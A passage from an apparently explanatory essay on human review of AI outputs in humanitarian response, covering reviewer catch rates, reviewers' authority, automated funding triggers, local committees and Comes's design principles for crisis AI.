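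These figures describe the AI's replies, not the reviewers' performance, and Annan does not say what share of faulty replies the reviewers catch. If 230 of every 1,000 replies are faulty, reviewers who catch 90% of them miss 23, while reviewers who catch 60% miss 92.

### Whether reviewers can really disagree

Utkar notes that validation takes time and expertise, both of which are scarce in an emergency. AI also tends to reduce the time spent on each case, which is much of its appeal. IRC staff reported working about 70% faster with the assistant. If an organisation uses all of the time saved to answer more questions, none of it is left for careful checking.

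Reviewers also need information that the system lacks. The unit in Myanmar knew the country's media well enough to recognise propaganda. But someone at headquarters reviewing a hunger forecast for northern Yemen may have only the figures that went into the model, and can then do little more than judge whether the forecast looks plausible.

Reviewers need the authority to disagree. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy reports that fewer than a quarter of aid organisations have a formal AI policy. Many reviewers therefore probably have no written right to reject an output. Mahanta and Johnson argue that oversight will be worse in organisations that discourage dissent.

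Hard triggers deliberately take this authority away, because people who can stop a payment may do so out of hesitation or under pressure. OCHA's wind-speed rule is a compromise. Agencies can release money when the model misses a storm, but they cannot block a release once the model's threshold is met. This should reduce missed storms but increase false alarms. The rule suits cases where inaction does more harm than a needless payment, provided the fund can afford the extra releases.

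Local committees are another option. *The Locals will Know* recommends multi-step triggers that combine forecasts with the judgement of local experts, and describes one such trigger that people in the Philippine province of Catanduanes helped design. These experts may have independent information that a distant reviewer lacks, but they may also face more local pressure.

### Comes's principles and decisions without a model

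In 2024, Comes, one of the researchers who studied the response to Typhoon Haiyan, proposed principles for designing AI for crisis decisions, arguing that general principles for human-centred AI do not fit crises well. One of the general principles is that people should be able to reverse an AI's actions, but many actions in a crisis are irreversible. Research on automation also tends to assume one operator with one machine, whereas a crisis involves many organisations and volunteers whose roles keep changing.

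Comes wanted the degree of automation to vary with the situation and with the strain on staff, who may be too overloaded to supervise every system. Designers should also settle conflicts between principles beforehand, for example by deciding how much explanation they would give up for a faster answer. Humanitarian principles such as humanity do not yet exist in a form that a program can apply. The third design principle is to design for the most vulnerable people, which means deciding whose views count, what to measure and how to combine conflicting preferences.

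These principles are a research agenda, and Comes did not test them. Comes suggested using simulation games to study how people and AI interact, since experiments in a real crisis could do harm. Comes also observed that automated triggers shift power to the people who choose the data, algorithms and thresholds.

There is a case for making some decisions without models, because a model may lack the decisive facts and cannot take responsibility for a mistake. Comes also cites a concern from earlier work on drones that automation may erode aid workers' skills and cut them off from the people they serve. The case is strongest where an error would be irreversible and no reviewer could detect it in time, such as when an agency decides whether a threatened family must leave a city tonight.

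However, decisions made without a model can still be biased. Expert committees appear to undercount hunger even without one, and Annan gives no pass rate for IRC staff answering questions on their own. An organisation that is unsure whether to use a model could run one in the background, hiding its outputs from staff so that they do not influence decisions, and then compare the model's outputs and the staff's judgements with what happened. Where outcomes can be checked, this would show whether the model would have helped.
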